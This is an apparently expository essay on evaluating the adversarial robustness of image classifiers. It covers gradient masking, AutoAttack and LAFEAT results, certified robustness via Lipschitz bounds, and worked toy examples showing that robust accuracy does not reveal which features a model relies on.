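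Even the scale of a network's scores can mask its gradient. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the lead of the correct class. A lead of 10 makes this factor about 0.00005, which is small but usable. If we multiply all the scores by 20, every prediction stays the same, but the lead becomes 200 and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the factor to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

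### How AutoAttack combines its attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which guards against such failures by running four different attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a difference of logits ratio that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

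The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks, from groups led by Mądry, Atzmon, Xiao and Pang, at perturbation budgets of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
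| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

The cross-entropy attack barely affects Pang's network, while the targeted attack makes it misclassify every image. Croce and Hein traced the same failure on Atzmon's network to the scale of the scores. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again. The random search beats every gradient-based attack on Xiao's network, which is one of the warning signs.

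Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks with deterministic outputs. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The exception was a network that Qin and colleagues had tested with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. The results also confirm the earlier doubt about Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training. Two networks trained with that method had reported accuracies of 58.6% and 66.9%, which fell to 29.35% and 26.93% under AutoAttack.

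AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for new defences. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu lowered this bound by also attacking a network's internal layers. They train a small linear classifier on the output of each block of layers, keeping the network itself fixed. The attack then maximises a single loss on a weighted mix of a classifier's class scores and the network's own. This can give the attack a useful gradient where the final output alone does not.

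A CIFAR-10 defence called manifold regularisation had a reported robust accuracy of 77.68%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 1.35% and LAFEAT to 0.21%. Another defence fell from 78.68% to 13.42% under AutoAttack and 11.09% under LAFEAT. Accuracy changed much less for networks with better-founded robustness. For example, a TRADES network scored 53.08% under AutoAttack and 52.94% under LAFEAT. When several strong and different attacks give such similar results, the true robust accuracy is probably not far below them, though this is not proof.

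### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as an answer to a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to use diverse attacks, check that the attacks have converged, and design attacks for the particular defence. AutoAttack's fixed settings help with diversity and convergence, but a defence with an unusual design may still need an attack designed for it.

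Researchers often run a reduced version. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40, and tests a quarter of the CIFAR images. Leaving out an attack can only raise the measured accuracy, and using fewer steps usually raises it. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of 2,500 images also has a margin of error of about two points, as large as many reported gains. Testing every network on the same images, as this paper does, makes comparisons between them more precise.

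An attack's strength also depends on the software used to run it, so a paper can name a strong attack but have run a weak version of it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on nine networks, allowing each attack the same number of passes through the network. They scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of perturbation budgets, to the best result any attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the loss function and the number of restarts.

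*Auto-ART* notes a similar problem with diffusion-based purification, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. Incorrect gradients had made these defences look more robust than they were. The paper lists as an open question which tests should be mandatory before anyone certifies a model as safe.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate proves that no perturbation below a stated size can change a model's answer. One way to get a certificate uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the model's scores can change as the input changes. For an L2 attack, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the guaranteed radius as

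$$\frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where $F_y(x)$ is the highest score and the numerator is its lead over the next one. A lead of 1 with $L = 1$ guarantees a radius of 0.71. A lead of 20 with $L = 100$ guarantees only 0.14, so a large lead means little if $L$ is unknown.

A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and with a large enough certificate. Robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under any attack. These two limits are close for one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, which has a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. No attack within the same budget can lower that network's accuracy on those images below 93.32%.

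Most adversarially trained networks have no comparable guarantee. We can bound $L$ by multiplying the constants of the layers, but 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, which makes the certificate useless. Exact verification is NP-complete for common networks. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This requires a lot of computation, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent, so a small certificate is not evidence that a network is vulnerable.

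Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to models with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at an L2 budget of 1. These certificates cover L2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate would need a radius of about 1.74 to cover every L-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255.

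### A certified model that uses a non-robust feature

Proving that a model is robust doesn't establish which features it uses. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a robust feature $r$ equals $y$, and a non-robust feature $n$ equals $0.1y$. The model predicts the sign of $r + n$, so both features have weight 1. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2.

The worst perturbation lowers $r$ to $0.8y$ and reverses $n$ to $-0.1y$. The margin is then $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ for every input, so accuracy under attack is 100%. Because the model is linear, this attack is exact and robust accuracy is also 100%. We can also certify this robustness, because the clean margin is 1.1 and falls by at most 2 per unit of budget, so no change below 0.55 per feature can flip the answer. All of these results hold even though the model gives the non-robust feature its full weight.

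In the table, the weight on $r$ stays at 1 and the weight on $n$ varies. The loss is the cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin.

| Weight on $n$ | Clean margin | Margin under attack | Loss under attack | Accuracy under attack | Smallest change that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.25 |
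| 9 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.74 | 0% | 0.19 |

Accuracy under attack stays at 100% for every weight on $n$ below 8, but as the weight increases, the margin under attack falls and the loss rises. Adversarial training with cross-entropy would therefore keep reducing the weight even though accuracy is already perfect. With the hinge loss, it would stop once the margin under attack reached 1. Doubling both weights of the original model is enough, since it raises that margin to 1.4.

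The margin under attack also doesn't show by itself how much a model relies on each feature. Doubling every weight doubles the margin without changing the model's relative reliance on the two features. A model that uses only $r$, with a weight of 0.875, also has a margin under attack of 0.7, but its clean margin is 0.875 rather than 1.1. In this example, the clean and attacked margins together determine both weights, but a deep network has far too many features for this calculation.

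Adversarially trained networks can also have similar average loss curves but substantially different accuracy under attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found this by recording each PGD step on 3,000 images per network from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The number of steps an attack needed to cause a mistake distinguished the networks more clearly than average loss did.

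Accuracy is more sensitive on real images than in the example because margins vary. If margins under attack are normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, accuracy is 84.1%. If reliance on a fragile feature lowers every margin by 0.1, accuracy falls to 80.9%. But a noisier robust feature could cause the same drop, so we can't tell from the drop alone which feature is responsible.

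### A successful attack with no feature behind it

The opposite error can occur when an attack succeeds by exploiting an adversarial bug. Suppose a model gives $r$ a weight of 1 and ignores $n$, but gives a weight of 5 to a third input that is always zero in natural data. An attacker can change this input by 0.2 and shift the score by 1. The margin under attack is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, and accuracy is 0%, although the model uses no non-robust feature. This model therefore has lower accuracy under attack than the one that relies on $n$.

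Nakkiran's task with black and white images showed that deep networks can have the same kind of flaw. So training that removes bugs can raise accuracy under attack while leaving the features as fragile as before. Crawford and colleagues interpret the effect of SAM this way.

### Testing reliance directly

Other tests give more specific information about features. The table compares them with accuracy under attack and shows how each one applies to the model that predicts the sign of $r + n$.

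| Test | Detects | Misses | Result for $r + n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Weaknesses that change answers within the budget | Reliance too weak to change an answer; whether a feature or a bug is responsible | 100%, as without $n$ |
| Shuffled features | Whether answers follow a known pattern | Patterns that researchers cannot isolate; weak reliance, if they record only accuracy | Accuracy stays at 100%, but the clean margin falls from 1.1 to 0.9 |
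| Transfer to other seeds | Whether an attack changed a pattern that similar networks also use | Features the attack left alone; patterns that only one network learned | No successful attacks to score |
| Probes on internal layers | Whether a layer encodes a pattern | Whether the output depends on it | Can find $n$ even if its output weight is zero |
| Smallest perturbation | How large a change the features in use withstand together | Which features they are and how much each one counts | 0.55, compared with 1.0 without $n$ |

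Shuffling gives the most direct evidence because it changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used this test and found that a robust PGD-trained network still used the patterns they had planted. They could run the test only because they knew the patterns. They consider identifying the robust and non-robust features of a real dataset to be as hard as solving adversarial robustness.

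A strong feature can also keep the model's answer correct when another feature is shuffled, so accuracy may not show that the model relies on the shuffled feature. In the example, reversing $n$ still leaves a margin of 0.9. Researchers can detect the reliance by comparing the model's scores, or by testing inputs that contain only the pattern. When $r$ is zero, the model classifies every input correctly from $n$ alone. However, such inputs look unlike the training images, so a deep network may respond to the pattern differently in them.

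Testing whether an attack transfers to networks trained from other seeds requires no planted patterns, so it can be done on natural images. Crawford and colleagues score only successful attacks, so their test gives no result when a robust network resists every attack. A larger attack budget produces successes, but it also makes more features count as non-robust. Their other check tests whether an attack still works after random crops and colour changes. It requires no extra networks, but it works only for networks trained with such changes, and the result depends heavily on how strong the changes are.

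A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe can predict a pattern, the layer encodes that pattern, but later layers may ignore it. Yu and colleagues attached probes to internal layers and perturbed images only to mislead a probe. The final predictions of several supposedly robust networks became wrong too, so the output must depend on something that the perturbation changed. But the perturbation changes many activations at once, and these probes predict the image's class, which they can do from either robust or non-robust features. To probe for one non-robust feature, researchers would again need to know what it is.

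The smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer can show differences that accuracy at a single budget misses. In the example, it falls from 1.0 to 0.55 when the model uses $n$, but accuracy at a budget of 0.2 stays the same because both values are well above that budget. For a whole test set, a curve of accuracy against budget gives the same information. Cinà and colleagues base their comparison on such curves because accuracy at one budget can be misleading. An ordinary search for the smallest perturbation may find a bug, unless networks trained from other seeds guide the search.

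Even an exact distance doesn't identify the features a model uses. A model that uses a single feature equal to $0.55y$, which is robust at a budget of 0.2, also changes its answer at 0.55. A model that relies on one moderately robust feature can thus have the same distance as one that combines a strong feature with a non-robust one.
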